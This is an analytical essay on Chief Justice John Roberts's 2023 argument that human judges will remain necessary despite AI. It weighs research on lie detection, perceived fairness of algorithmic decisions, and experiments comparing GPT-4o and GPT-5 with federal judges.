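# John Roberts's argument that human judges will remain necessary despite AI

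## What Roberts argued

John G. Roberts Jr. has been Chief Justice of the United States since September 2005. His annual report on the federal judiciary, published on 31 December 2023, was about artificial intelligence. He wrote that some people might wonder whether judges were "about to become obsolete". He answered, "I am sure we are not", as quoted in The Akron Legal News' *Chief Justice Roberts weighs in on AI and the law* (2024).

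The year-end report is an essay and binds no court. Roberts uses it to address what he calls "a major issue relevant to the whole federal court system"; the 2022 report was about threats of violence against judges. The 2023 report ran to 13 pages, and CNN noted that much of it recounted how earlier technology had improved the courts. Roberts described the typewriter, the photocopier, which the Supreme Court did not have until 1969, and electronic filing. His argument that machines cannot replace judges follows that history and takes up only a few paragraphs, with a sentence or two for most of his reasons.

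That year, ChatGPT, a large language model (LLM, an AI system trained on text that answers in text), had passed several law school exams, as Amy Howe recalled in *AI won't displace human judges, but will affect judiciary*. Roberts mentioned reports from law professors that AI could earn Bs on assignments and pass the bar exam. LLMs also sometimes hallucinate, meaning they present false content as fact, and this had embarrassed lawyers. In legal work, the typical hallucination is a citation to a case that does not exist. Roberts's comment on filings with such citations was "Always a bad idea." *Calling Balls and Strikes on Artificial Intelligence with Justice Roberts* (Calvert, 2024) describes two instances. A federal judge sanctioned two lawyers and their firm for submitting opinions that ChatGPT had invented and standing by them after the court questioned them. In the other instance, which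 became news days before Roberts published, Donald Trump's former lawyer Michael Cohen had given his own lawyer citations from Google Bard, and three non-existent cases ended up in a motion.

### Two kinds of court

Some of Roberts's reasons concern trial courts and others appellate courts. A trial court hears witnesses, decides what happened when the evidence conflicts, and passes sentence. An appellate court reviews a lower court's decision, mostly on the written record, so its judges seldom watch a witness or a defendant speak. Roberts said in Buffalo in May 2025 that trial courts have "primary responsibility" for the facts and that he and his colleagues do not want to second-guess them (Rev, *Justice Roberts Fireside Chat*).

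Roberts wrote in 2023 about judges at sentencing, a job he has not held. His own experience is in appeals. After his early government service, he looked for a law firm that would let him do only appeals, and he first became a judge in 2003, on a federal appeals court in Washington. When Judge Lawrence Vilardo remarked in Buffalo that Roberts had not tried cases, Roberts agreed.

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, determines the result once the court knows the facts, while a standard, such as the duty to take reasonable care, requires the court to make a judgment. Roberts calls a question that the law leaves to this kind of judgment a "gray area."

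### Line calls and gray areas

Roberts begins his case for human judges with tennis, in a passage that Mark Sherman quoted in *John Roberts’ annual report for the Supreme Court* (2024). Many tournaments, including the US Open, have replaced line judges with optical technology that determines whether a 130-mile-an-hour serve landed in or out. These calls require accuracy to the millimeter but no discretion, since "the ball either did or did not hit the line". But legal decisions, Roberts writes, "often involve gray areas that still require application of human judgment".

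A line call applies a rule, so the comparison explains why a machine could take it over, but it does less to explain why a machine could not apply a standard. Even if a task calls for judgment, Roberts needs his other premises to show that the judgment has to be human. The word "often" also leaves much of the law outside his argument. In Buffalo, Roberts gave the example of a filing deadline that might be ten days or twelve, where it matters more that the court settle the question than that it settle it correctly. Once a court has done so, counting the days takes no more discretion than calling a serve.

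Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and typographer who published a long commentary on the report, objects to how Roberts's tennis analogy represents AI. He accepts that many legal questions involve gray areas. But he points out that engineers designed electronic line-calling for a single purpose and optimized it to be factually correct, while the popular AI models produce plausible language that may or may not be true. He argues that anyone who takes the tennis system as a picture of AI will trust LLMs too much on questions that have a definite answer, such as whether a cited case exists. This objection does not weaken Roberts's conclusion and even adds a reason for it. It does weaken the analogy's suggestion that machines should handle the exact questions and people the gray ones, because LLMs write fluently about gray areas and their notorious failures of 2023 were on a matter of plain fact.

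### The defendant at sentencing

Roberts writes, "Machines cannot fully replace key actors in court." His example is a judge listening to an allocution, the statement a convicted defendant makes before sentencing. The judge gauges the defendant's sincerity partly by how the defendant looks and sounds. Roberts says much can depend on an unsteady hand or voice, sweat, a pause, a shift of tone or a glance away.

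Roberts's example concerns allocution, the defendant's statement before sentencing. By then the court has settled the question of guilt, and the judge is deciding whether the defendant's remorse is real and how much it should count. Roberts does not defend human fact-finding or judging witnesses by their demeanor in this passage, although similar reasoning might extend to a witness whose word is in dispute.

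Roberts then writes that most people "still trust humans more than machines" to notice these signs and draw the right inferences from them. Calvert summarized this as a claim that AI cannot measure a defendant's sincerity or notice a quivering voice, but Roberts did not go that far. A microphone can register a quiver, and Roberts's claim about trust would be true even if machines read such signs better than judges do, as long as most people did not believe they did. It would become false if public opinion changed. Butterick expects that someone will eventually offer AI successors to the lie detector and try to make today's trust in humans look quaint. The premise about demeanor therefore depends on how well judges read a speaker and on whom people trust to do it, both of which researchers have studied.

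Roberts makes a related claim when discussing software that estimates whether a defendant will flee or reoffend. He cites studies of a "human-AI fairness gap", people's tendency to rate a human judge's decision as fairer than a machine's. He introduces it with "At least at present", as quoted in The Indiana Lawyer's *AI latest technological frontier impacting judiciary*. The gap concerns whole decisions, so studies of it do not settle whether people trust a judge to read a nervous speaker.

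### Appeals and new law

Appellate judges seldom observe people's demeanor in court, so Roberts gives other reasons why they will remain necessary. He notes that many appeals depend on whether a lower court abused its discretion. Under this deferential test, appellate judges ask whether the lower court's choice fell outside the range the law allows, not whether they would have made the same choice. The limits of that range depend on the facts of each case, so the test inherently involves gray areas. Other appeals raise questions that no earlier law has settled, and judges must decide how the law should develop. Roberts describes AI as "based largely on existing information", which he says can inform these decisions "but not make" them.

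Butterick agrees and makes the point more specific. He argues that models learn from past data, while law is meant to shape future behavior. If the United States legalized marijuana next week, he says, every existing model would answer legal questions about it poorly until its makers retrained it. This example is dated because a current model can look up a new statute or read one that a user supplies, so stale training data is a much smaller obstacle than it was. The harder part of the premise still holds, because somebody must choose what direction the law takes and past material does not dictate the choice. But human judges also reason from existing information, mostly earlier cases, and Roberts does not explain what they add to it.

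In Buffalo, Roberts explained that he keeps his law clerks, the young lawyers who research cases and help with opinions, for only one year. He does not want them to get "too good at what you're supposed to do", because the judge must be the one doing the work. He did not mention AI, but he was distinguishing between helping with a decision and making it, as he had in 2023. This hints that the distinction has more to do with who bears responsibility than with who is able to decide.

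### The two predictions

Near the end of the report, Roberts predicts that "human judges will be around for a while". With "equal confidence" he predicts that AI will significantly affect judicial work, "particularly at the trial level". He expects it to change both how judges do their job and how they understand AI's role in the cases before them. Butterick thinks Roberts focuses on the wrong group, because judges are a tiny share of the people involved with the courts, and what lawyers and litigants file with the help of AI may matter more than any tool a judge adopts. Roberts left the proper uses of AI in litigation to committees of the Judicial Conference. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials have since moved closer to shelving the resulting effort to write rules.

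Roberts's phrase "cannot fully replace" is a claim about what machines are able to do, and "fully" allows them to take over parts of the work. "For a while" is a forecast without a date. The forecast could come true even if all his premises were false, because the Constitution lets federal judges serve during good behavior, in practice for life, and replacing them with machines would require far-reaching legal change. A future government might also choose cheap machines that did the job worse, and then the forecast could fail even though the claim about ability was true.

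Roberts warns that AI risks "dehumanizing the law", which is the closest he comes to a moral objection to machines serving as judges. He does not argue at any length that they should be kept from the role no matter how capable they become.

### Balls and strikes

At his 2005 confirmation hearing, Roberts compared judges to umpires, who apply the rules and do not make them. He said he would remember that "it's my job to call balls and strikes ...", a line quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Roberts' Umpire Analogy is not Quite as Simple as it Seems*. Calling a pitch is nearly the same task as calling a serve, so this earlier comparison seems to place judges among the people whom machines replaced in his newer one. Above the Law's *Roberts Explains That Artificial Intelligence Can’t Replace Judges* (2024) made the same point as a joke at his expense.

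Roberts's 2005 comparison of judges to umpires is partly compatible with his argument about AI. He was describing a limited role in which judges serve the law and do not write it, and a judge who applies a vague standard is still applying the law. His remarks about appeals are harder to reconcile with the comparison, because deciding how the law should develop in a new area comes close to making rules, which umpires do not do. The comparison fits better with formalism, the view that judges should decide by legal rules alone, without regard to sympathy or consequences.

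Roberts still held that view in June 2025, when he told a conference of federal judges that "it's not your job to decide what the right result should look like", as Kelsey Dallas reported in *Memorable moments from Chief Justice John Roberts' remarks to 4th Circuit judges*. He acknowledged that a judge should recheck the starting assumptions if they lead to an extraordinarily improbable result. The more judging consists of following legal analysis wherever it leads, the less of it requires a human for the reasons Roberts gave in 2023.

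Baseball has since introduced, for the 2026 season, the system that Ronald Blum described in *5 things to know about robot umpires coming to MLB* (2025). A human umpire still makes each call, but players can appeal it to a computer, whose decision is final. The phrase "cannot fully replace" does not rule out a similar court, in which a human judge rules first and a computer decides appeals.

### Remarks before and since

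Roberts was speaking about machines in court well before ChatGPT. At Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in April 2017, the institute's president asked whether he could foresee a day when smart machines would assist with courtroom fact-finding or even judicial decisions. "It's a day that's here," he answered, adding that it was straining the judiciary. Adam Liptak (2017), in *Sent to prison by secret algorithm*, suggested that Roberts might have been thinking of Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin man whose sentencing judge had consulted a proprietary risk score. In a speech at his daughter's high school graduation, Roberts said he did not fear that machines would start thinking like people, but worried that "we will start thinking like machines" (ABA Journal, *'Beware the robots,' chief justice tells high school graduates*).

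Roberts has since repeated the 2023 report's conclusion in stronger terms, at least as reporters have relayed it. Bloomberg Government's *Chief Justice Roberts Says Court Criticism Shouldn’t Be Personal* (2025) paraphrases his remarks at Georgetown University on 12 May 2025. He said that he did not foresee AI as a substitute for human judges, because a machine would not be able to make the sensitive decision whether a defendant should go to jail. The paraphrase lacks the report's qualifiers "fully" and "for a while". He called the idea of an AI-generated opinion in his own voice "a real brave new world".

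His fullest later comments came on 17 March 2026 at Rice University, in conversation with Judge Lee Rosenthal. He said people thinking of law school must realize that being a lawyer will be "a different job", since a lawyer who wants something researched can now ask AI. Rice University's *Inside the court* quotes him as adding, "Now, AI will make mistakes, but so do young lawyers." This standard is milder than the one in his 2023 comment on fake citations, because it compares AI's errors with those of the person who would otherwise do the work. He applied it to legal research by beginners, but judges make mistakes too, and extending the comparison to them would challenge his argument that human judges will remain necessary.

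According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Other Comments From Chief Justice Roberts* (2026), Roberts suggested that a judge who contradicts an AI system will need a "great deal of courage", and he called courage an overlooked judicial virtue. In 2023 he had responded to the fear that AI would replace judges. The judge he described at Rice still has the job but may hesitate to contradict the AI. That would be consistent with his prediction that human judges will be around for a while, but it leaves open how much of the deciding they will do.

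## Can judges read sincerity, and whom do people trust to do it?

Roberts's belief that a judge can learn from an unsteady voice has a long legal tradition behind it. Courts treat demeanor (how a person looks and sounds while speaking) as evidence of honesty. Appellate courts defer to a trial judge's findings of fact largely because the trial judge saw and heard the witnesses. In the lecture *Would you believe it?*, UK Supreme Court justice Leggatt (2022) quoted two classic statements of this view before attacking it. Lord Sumner wrote that appellate judges who have not seen the witnesses are in a "permanent position of disadvantage as against the trial judge". Lord Shaw wrote in 1919 that a witness's hesitation, or "even the turns of an eyelid", can leave an impression that the printed page cannot reproduce.

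American judges have reasoned the same way. Wellborn's *Demeanor* (1991) quotes a 1949 opinion in which Judge Jerome Frank observed that a liar's story may seem uncontradicted to someone who only reads it, even though the liar's grimaces and tone contradicted it at trial. If so, part of the evidence exists only in the courtroom, and whoever decides the case has to be there to see and hear it.

Leggatt accepts that a witness's face and voice give people impressions that a transcript does not preserve, but he objects to the unspoken assumption that these impressions reliably indicate honesty. He argues that this is an empirical claim, which judges cannot establish by citing earlier judges who believed it. Most lawyers do seem to believe it. When the organizers polled his audience of about 200 before the lecture, 85% agreed that demeanor may offer important information about whether a witness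 is honest.

### How well people detect lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 206 studies, in which 24,483 people tried to tell whether 4,435 speakers were lying. They did not know the speakers and had no polygraph or special training. In a typical study, 41 people, usually college students, each judged 16 statements lasting under a minute. Most studies used equal numbers of lies and truths.

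On average, people judged 54% of the statements correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. They tended to believe what they heard, so they did better with honest speakers, recognizing about 61% of the truths and just under 48% of the lies. Suppose that 100 people speak and half of them lie. At those rates, the results would be as follows, in whole people:

| | Judged to be lying | Judged to be truthful |
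|---|---|---|
| 50 liars | 24 | 26 |
| 50 truthful speakers | 19 | 31 |

Observers would misjudge 45 or 46 of the 100 speakers. They would call 43 people liars and be right about 24 of them, so the probability that someone they called a liar had lied would be between 55% and 56%, up from 50% for any speaker. Bond and DePaulo's average for such judgments is 55.84%. If only 20 of the 100 speakers were lying, the probability would rise from 20% to about 24%.

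Judges have more practice than college students, but practice does not seem to help. Bond and DePaulo's data included 2,842 people whose occupations might make them experts, and Leggatt reports that they also averaged about 54%. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail*, note that professionals who routinely assess credibility do no better than others. There is also little sign that a few people are unusually good at it. In a second meta-analysis, published in 2008 and also described by Leggatt, Bond and DePaulo compared the best and worst individual scores within each study. The average gap was 44.38 percentage points, compared with the 44.18 expected from chance alone.

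People do poorly partly because they look for the wrong signs. When researchers asked almost 5,000 people in 75 countries how they could tell that someone was lying, nearly two-thirds answered that liars avoid eye contact. But DePaulo and others examined 158 possible cues in 2003 and found almost no correlation between lying and looking away. Bennett (2015), then a federal trial judge in Iowa, wrote that a trembling hand and stammering speech also have little or nothing to do with truthfulness. Roberts's list of signs that a judge might notice includes both an unsteady hand and a glance away.

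People also differ in how honest they look, whether or not they are lying. The psychologist Tim Levine selected recordings of speakers whose demeanor either matched or contradicted their actual honesty. Observers usually judged 70% to 80% of the matched speakers correctly, but only 30% to 40% of the others. Experienced US government agents did worst with honest-looking liars, who fooled them 85% of the time. Leggatt infers that the agents were more sensitive to demeanor than laypeople and therefore easier to mislead.

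### Seeing, hearing and reading

Wellborn, a law professor, went further than Leggatt and argued that watching a witness may make judgments of credibility less accurate. In a 1968 experiment he describes, about 150 people assessed interviews in which a student either had or had not altered an exam paper before asking for a new grade. Those who watched the interviews were right 58% of the time, compared with about 77% for those who heard a recording or read a transcript.

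The interviewees in that experiment were acting, which is a serious weakness, and later results are less dramatic. In a 1979 experiment with real lies, people judging factual answers were right 62.5% of the time when they read a transcript and 63.7% when they had full sound and picture. Observers who saw the speakers without hearing them did slightly worse than chance. There is also little support in Bond and DePaulo's larger body of data for the idea that seeing a speaker does harm, since people who could see and hear a speaker were about as accurate as people who could only hear. The safer conclusion is that seeing a speaker adds little and that most of the useful information is in the words. That is enough to undermine the reason appellate courts give for their deference.

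Laboratory lies differ from courtroom lies, most obviously in what the liar risks. More than 40% of the groups in Bond and DePaulo's analysis judged speakers who had some incentive to succeed. The incentive made no significant difference to accuracy, according to Leggatt, although motivated speakers looked more deceptive. Bond and DePaulo suspected that someone with a great deal at stake may look like a liar while telling the truth. A frightened but sincere defendant would be in that position. Still, experimenters cannot offer incentives comparable to avoiding years in prison, so their results do not rule out that lies told under such pressure are easier to spot.

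Wellborn thought that cross-examination and the other evidence at a trial probably make demeanor harder to use. Suspicious questioning puts honest people under stress, and observers mistake the stress for deceit. He had experimental evidence for the effect of suspicion, but his view of trials as a whole was partly conjecture, and he called for more research.

Leggatt thinks judges can still detect lies through inconsistencies and sometimes through cross-examination. This is a good defense of judges as fact-finders, but it gives little support to Roberts's premise. Checking testimony against emails, bank records and the witness's earlier statements is work on text, which an LLM can also do, and it does not require watching the witness's hands.

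In *Justice and Nonverbal Communication in a Post-pandemic World*, Denault and Patterson (2020) warn courts against making video trials permanent and offer a better argument for having people in the room. They accept that visible cues to lying are faint, but point out that many cues in speech and wording are faint too, so ignoring faces will not necessarily make judges more rational. Gestures help listeners understand what a witness means, particularly when the words are ambiguous, and expressions help people coordinate a conversation. A judge who notices that a witness is confused can rephrase the question. These are reasons to value presence even if demeanor is a poor guide to lying, but they differ from the reason Roberts gave.

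### Remorse at sentencing

Research on lying applies only indirectly to Roberts's example, a defendant's remorse. An experimenter who asks people to lie knows which statements are false, but nobody has a comparable record of which convicted defendants are sorry. So there is no accuracy rate for remorse to compare with the 54%, and a judge who misreads a defendant may never find out.

In *Remorse and Judging*, law professor Susan Bandes (2020) calls it "an article of faith" that judges can and should evaluate remorse when they pass sentence. She writes that judges rely on body language and allocution, and that their interpretations are full of "unstated rules about what counts as remorse". She acknowledges that researchers have not studied the process much, but is convinced that false impressions of remorse taint sentences. She told Slate that judges and juries make high-stakes decisions on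 such impressions "too often", according to DePaul University College of Law's *Professor Susan Bandes interviews with Slate magazine*.

Judges sometimes put this reliance in writing. Denault (2020), in *Misconceptions About Nonverbal Cues to Deception*, cites an Ontario judge who wrote that year that body language and eye contact can be "of great assistance" in weighing submissions about a sentence. Denault says research has not identified any movement or facial expression that confirms or disproves remorse. He adds that judges get little feedback on such assessments and need not mention them in their decisions, and that appellate courts rarely review them because appellate judges did not see the witness. The deference that Lord Sumner defended therefore also shields mistaken assessments from correction.

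These mistakes may affect some defendants more than others. Everett and Nienstedt found that race and ethnicity affected how people evaluated expressions of remorse. The law review article *Judging Remorse* lists oversimplified views of mental illness among the problems in identifying remorse. A defendant whose illness or medication flattens their expression may seem indifferent, and one who grew up lowering their eyes before authority may seem evasive. Roberts's list of signs doesn't account for these differences, although a judge who knows the defendant's history could.

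Roberts's defenders could give up the claim that judges can detect sincerity. Allocution also lets a defendant address the person who is about to pass sentence, and that may matter even if that person reads sincerity badly. The case for a human judge would then depend on what makes a proceeding fair, not on skill at reading people.

### Could a machine do better?

Welty, in *Human Lie Detectors*, raised the possibility that courts might monitor testimony with computer programs. Such programs had shown promise in detecting lies from verbal patterns, such as fewer first-person pronouns and more words for negative emotion. He argued that courts had excluded the polygraph as unreliable while relying on human assessments that were even less reliable. The comparison is fair and gives a reason to test machines, but people's weakness at detecting lies does not show that machines are good at it.

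If a glance has almost no connection with lying, measuring it more precisely than a judge can will not help. A machine would have to detect something that people miss, perhaps a combination of weak signs or a pattern in the wording. Training it would require many examples in which somebody had independently established who was lying, preferably under conditions like those of a trial. Verdicts are a poor substitute, because a system trained on them would partly learn whom judges and juries tend to believe.

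Measured accuracy also depends on which speakers are used in the test. Levine's observers looked like excellent lie detectors when he showed them only speakers whose demeanor matched their honesty, and a machine could score well for the same reason. The problem is worse for remorse because there is no independent record of who felt it that could be used to train or test a system. A system trained on past sentencing remarks might predict very well which defendants a judge would find sincere, but its developers would still not know which defendants were sincere.

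### The human-AI fairness gap

The poor results of human observers do not refute Roberts's claim about public trust. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, studied the broader gap in how fair people consider human and AI judges. In September 2020 they recruited 1,710 people, roughly representative of the US population. Each read one story about a man named John Smith, who lost in every version. He was denied a refund for a camera, refused bail on a drug charge or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter.

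The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, whether John had a hearing, and whether people could understand how the decision-maker had reached the result. Participants then rated how far they agreed that the procedure was fair, on a scale from 1 to 7. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story. The average effects on the fairness rating were:

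| Change in the story | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| John has a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| People can understand the decision | +0.305 | +0.295 |

The gap in perceived fairness is modest, about half a point on a seven-point scale. In the second experiment, participants rated an algorithm that offered a hearing and an understandable decision about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. But these features also improved the ratings of human judges, so a human who offered both was still rated fairer than an algorithm that did the same. A defendant who makes an allocution before a human judge already has a hearing, so adding one before an algorithm would not close the gap.

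Two results fit poorly with Roberts's explanation of why people prefer human judges. The gap was not significantly larger for the manslaughter sentence than for the camera refund, although only the sentence required a moral assessment of the defendant. Chen and colleagues also estimated how much of the gap in the bail story came from different beliefs about the decision-maker. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3%, beliefs about thoroughness for 27.3%, beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective for 12.0%, and beliefs about whether John felt he could voice his arguments for 2.0%. These estimates depend on strong assumptions that the researchers could not verify. If the estimates are roughly right, people prefer human judges mostly because they expect them to do the job better, and good evidence that a machine was more accurate might change their minds.

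The experiments are a limited test of Roberts's argument because the researchers stipulated an ability that he said most people doubt machines have. In the versions with a hearing before an algorithm, participants read that the algorithm "is able to evaluate John's credibility and emotions". They were also reading about somebody else's case. The Nation (2026) argues that robot judges only compute and cannot reproduce the feeling of having someone listen to your argument. The ratings suggest that onlookers see some point in a hearing before a machine, but they cannot show how a defendant would feel after speaking to one.

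In later experiments on decisions by public authorities, Henning and Langenbach (2024, *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*) found that giving reasons made both human and automated decisions seem fairer. Reasons tailored closely enough to the individual helped automated decisions more, which removed most of the gap in perceived fairness. An LLM can write individualized reasons cheaply, but they may not describe how the system actually reached its decision, and people could come to trust a machine more even if it is no more accurate.

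The same problem arises when a human has the final say. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 participants about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Some read about a human or an algorithm deciding alone, and others about a human who decided after consulting an algorithm's recommendation. According to NJB's seminar notice of the same title, the researchers also varied whether the human judge's review was thorough or brief.

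Adding a human reviewer eliminated the gap overall, even when the review was minimal. This supports Roberts's view that people want a human judge, but it also suggests that they do not require the judge to do much. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight gives legitimacy to a flawed algorithm. A human reviewer closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals.

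## Do gray areas need a human judge?

Roberts argues that when the law leaves a question to judgment, a person must exercise that judgment. This argument does not depend on what a judge can observe in person. An appellate judge works mostly from the written record, which an LLM can also read, so being physically present gives a human no advantage there. Legal scholars were debating Roberts's claim before ChatGPT existed, and since 2025 some have also tested it by giving LLMs cases that human judges had decided in earlier experiments.

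### Judging a machine by its opinions

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, argued that courts should accept an AI judge if its opinions persuade as well as those of human judges. He presented the argument as a thought experiment, when no program could yet draft a competent opinion. His first principle is to evaluate the result, not the process. A program that diagnoses diseases reliably enough is a good diagnostician, whether or not anyone calls it intelligent, and he would treat a program that writes sound opinions the same way.

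Volokh proposed a contest, which he named after John Henry, the folk hero who raced a steam drill. A program and perhaps ten average human performers would complete the same tasks, and a panel of experts would grade the work without knowing who had produced it. The program would pass if it did at least as well as the average human. It would not have to match the best judges, because courts cannot fill every seat with them. But a program considered for the Supreme Court would have to match experienced appellate judges rather than the average candidate for a state trial court.

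The panel would grade legal decisions by how persuasive they were. Volokh reasoned that if a program can write a convincing brief for either side, it can write an argument for each possible result and then select the most convincing one. If that argument persuades the experts, they have concluded that its result is correct. He expected this step from writing briefs to judging to be his most controversial claim. He would first use AI for lesser tasks, such as interpreting for witnesses and drafting opinions, and let it decide cases if judges kept adopting its drafts. He set aside fact-finding, which he said needed a different test. He also worried about hacking and acknowledged that AI judges would probably require constitutional amendments.

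One direct answer to Roberts is that where nobody can prove a legal conclusion right, lawyers already judge an opinion by whether it convinces them, and they could judge a machine's opinion the same way. Researchers at Stanford have since run something close to Volokh's contest. The University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026) reports that sixteen US law professors wrote 40 typical questions from contracts courses and rated answers by colleagues and by AI without knowing which was which. They rated the AI answers higher, and flagged 3.53% of them as harmful, compared with 12.06% of the professors' answers (Salinas, 2026). Writing short answers for students is a much smaller task than deciding a dispute on a full record. But the researchers chose law because it often has no single correct answer, and the professors still preferred the AI answers.

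In *John Roberts Thinks Judges Like Him Are Too Important to Be Replaced*, Mystal (2024) challenged Roberts's comparison of judges with AI by criticizing the judges. Elie Mystal, who covers the courts for The Nation, expected that an application would soon take a set of facts and produce the "right" legal outcome, which he considers most of what judges do. He thinks the current Supreme Court resolves contested questions in whatever way most benefits Republicans, fundamentalist Christians or wealthy conservatives. On this view, gray areas give judges room to act on their biases. Mystal does not want ChatGPT on the Supreme Court, but he doubts it would do much worse than the justices. His column is a polemic and offers no data on how judges decide. He does identify a gap in Roberts's reasoning, because the existence of gray areas does not show that people handle them well. However, an LLM could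 also have political biases, so Mystal's complaint is a stronger argument against the current justices than for replacing them with AI.

### Fluent text and legal reasoning

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein reject persuasion as the test for AI judging in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026). They were responding to lawyers and scholars who have asked LLMs to interpret contracts and statutes, or to decide whole cases. The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky, for instance, gave Claude entire case files and asked it to write judicial opinions. Grimmelmann and his co-authors call the result "Potemkin interpretation" because they think it looks impressive but has no legal reasoning behind it.

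They argue that people accept judicial opinions as legitimate because an opinion represents the work of reasoning in a principled way from legal sources to a conclusion. When only people wrote opinions, a convincing one was fair evidence that someone had done that work. LLMs can produce the text without doing that work. If so, persuasiveness has become weaker evidence of sound reasoning just when programs can pass Volokh's test.

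They describe two problems that must be solved before judges use LLMs to interpret law. The first is that the answers are unreliable. When they re-examined examples from the proponents' work, small changes to the model, its settings or its input often changed the answer, sometimes enough to alter the outcome of a case. The second is that even a perfectly stable LLM might fail to reveal what a contract's words mean to the people who use them. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, also found LLMs' legal interpretations unstable and poorly matched to human judgments.

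Grimmelmann and his co-authors take no position on whether judging requires moral faculties or whether a computer could have them, and they allow that further work may close both gaps. They compare LLMs with trademark surveys, another empirical method that had to meet standards of rigor before courts would rely on it. Their position supports Roberts's forecast that human judges will be around for a while, but not his stronger claim that machines "cannot" replace them.

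Volokh could reply that nobody can inspect a human judge's reasoning either, and two sets of experiments on federal judges support that reply.

### The war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a case that federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. Eric Posner is a law professor at the University of Chicago, where Shivam Saran worked with him. In the earlier experiment, reported in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave the judges 55 minutes to decide a slightly modified version of a real war-crimes appeal from an international tribunal.

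The experiment varied whether the materials portrayed the defendant as sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. This gave four versions of the case, and each judge decided only one. If judges who read about a sympathetic defendant decide differently from those who read about an unsympathetic one, sympathy is the likely cause, because the rest of the file is the same.

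Sympathy influenced the 31 judges, but precedent did not. GPT-4o followed precedent closely and showed no effect of sympathy, as law students had in the earlier research. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, with little success. They concluded that it was "a formalist judge, not a human judge", because it went by the legal rules alone.

It is fair to say that the model obeyed the law and the judges did not when it came to sympathy, because the experimenters chose details about the defendant that were legally irrelevant. The same claim is less fair for precedent. Spamann and Kloehn described the precedent as weak, so how much weight it deserved was a gray area, and a judge who gave it little weight was not clearly wrong. The experiment shows that people and GPT-4o used this discretion differently, but not who used it better. Posner and Saran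 say that the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on questions about the nature of law that scholars have failed to settle for centuries.

### Which state's law applies

Posner and Saran's second paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a newer model, GPT-5, and a more ordinary dispute. The case came from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters* (2022), which gave 61 federal judges realistic materials about a car accident and 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the claim. The accident happened in one state and the parties lived in the other, and the choice of law could determine whether a cap on damages applied.

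Klerman and Spamann also varied the state where the court sat. A Wyoming court applies the law of the place where the accident happened. This is a rule, and it settles which law applies once the judge knows where the cars collided. A South Dakota court applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which is a standard. Finally, they varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic. Three features with two options each give eight versions of the case.

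GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Random guessing would be right half the time, since there were only two states to choose from. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, although some other LLMs did.

Posner and Saran, like Klerman and Spamann, define an error as a departure from the law, but they caution that a departure is not always lawless. A standard gives judges discretion, and a judge may be using it to reach a result that a surface reading would not suggest. The South Dakota version uses a standard that requires the judge to weigh connections to two states, and a judge who weighs them unusually has not necessarily made a mistake. The Wyoming version uses a rule, so a judge who applies the wrong state's law has made a mistake. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference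 was not statistically significant.

In one respect, the judges' choices look more like habit than considered discretion. Judges who were supposed to apply the open-ended standard tended to follow the older place-of-accident rule, which somewhat surprised Klerman and Spamann. In a 2021 draft, they also reported that many judges chose full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap on damages. That pattern is easier to defend, since those judges may have wanted an injured person to recover the whole loss. But Klerman and Spamann found no effect of sympathy for a particular party, so their experiment does not confirm the war-crimes study's suggestion that judges bend the law for deserving parties.

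The result is awkward for Roberts because the South Dakota version involves the kind of legal test he would call a gray area. GPT-5 handled the vague test as consistently as the precise one. But the researchers could score the answers only because they thought the standard pointed to one state. A score of 100% would be meaningless in a dispute where the connections were evenly balanced.

### Posner's case for human judges

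Posner does not want machines to replace judges. In a lecture on 16 April 2026, summarized in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he returned to the law students who had decided like GPT-4o and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The 2025 paper had made the same point by calling the judges' apparent weakness a strength. It explained, in a passage quoted by Norton and Rapoport (2025), that human judges can depart from rules that would produce "bad outcomes from a moral, social, or policy standpoint".

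He named three obstacles to replacing judges with AI. An LLM cannot reliably explain itself, because the reasons it writes may not be what produced its decision. Judges also belong to an institution whose hierarchies, relations between jurisdictions, and political and social pressures would be hard to reproduce. He calls the third obstacle the "paradox of the official story". Judicial opinions justify decisions in formal legal terms that may not match how the judges reached them, so an LLM that learns from opinions learns the justifications but not the practice behind them.

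Posner's first and third obstacles work against each other. If judges' published reasons often differ from their real ones, then judges and LLMs both give unreliable explanations. The third obstacle also counts against machines only if the unofficial practice is better than the official one, as Posner thinks it often is. Roberts can less easily agree, because he urged formalism on federal judges in 2025. By that standard, GPT-5 did what a judge should do in the accident case, while about half of the federal judges did not.

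The second obstacle is harder to address with an experiment. *Judge AI* and *Silicon Formalism* compare decisions one at a time, but courts also divide authority, correct one another and answer to the public. *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* questions the common assumption that a system can replace a judge if it produces the same outcomes and justifications. Courts may also produce other things that a test like Volokh's would miss.

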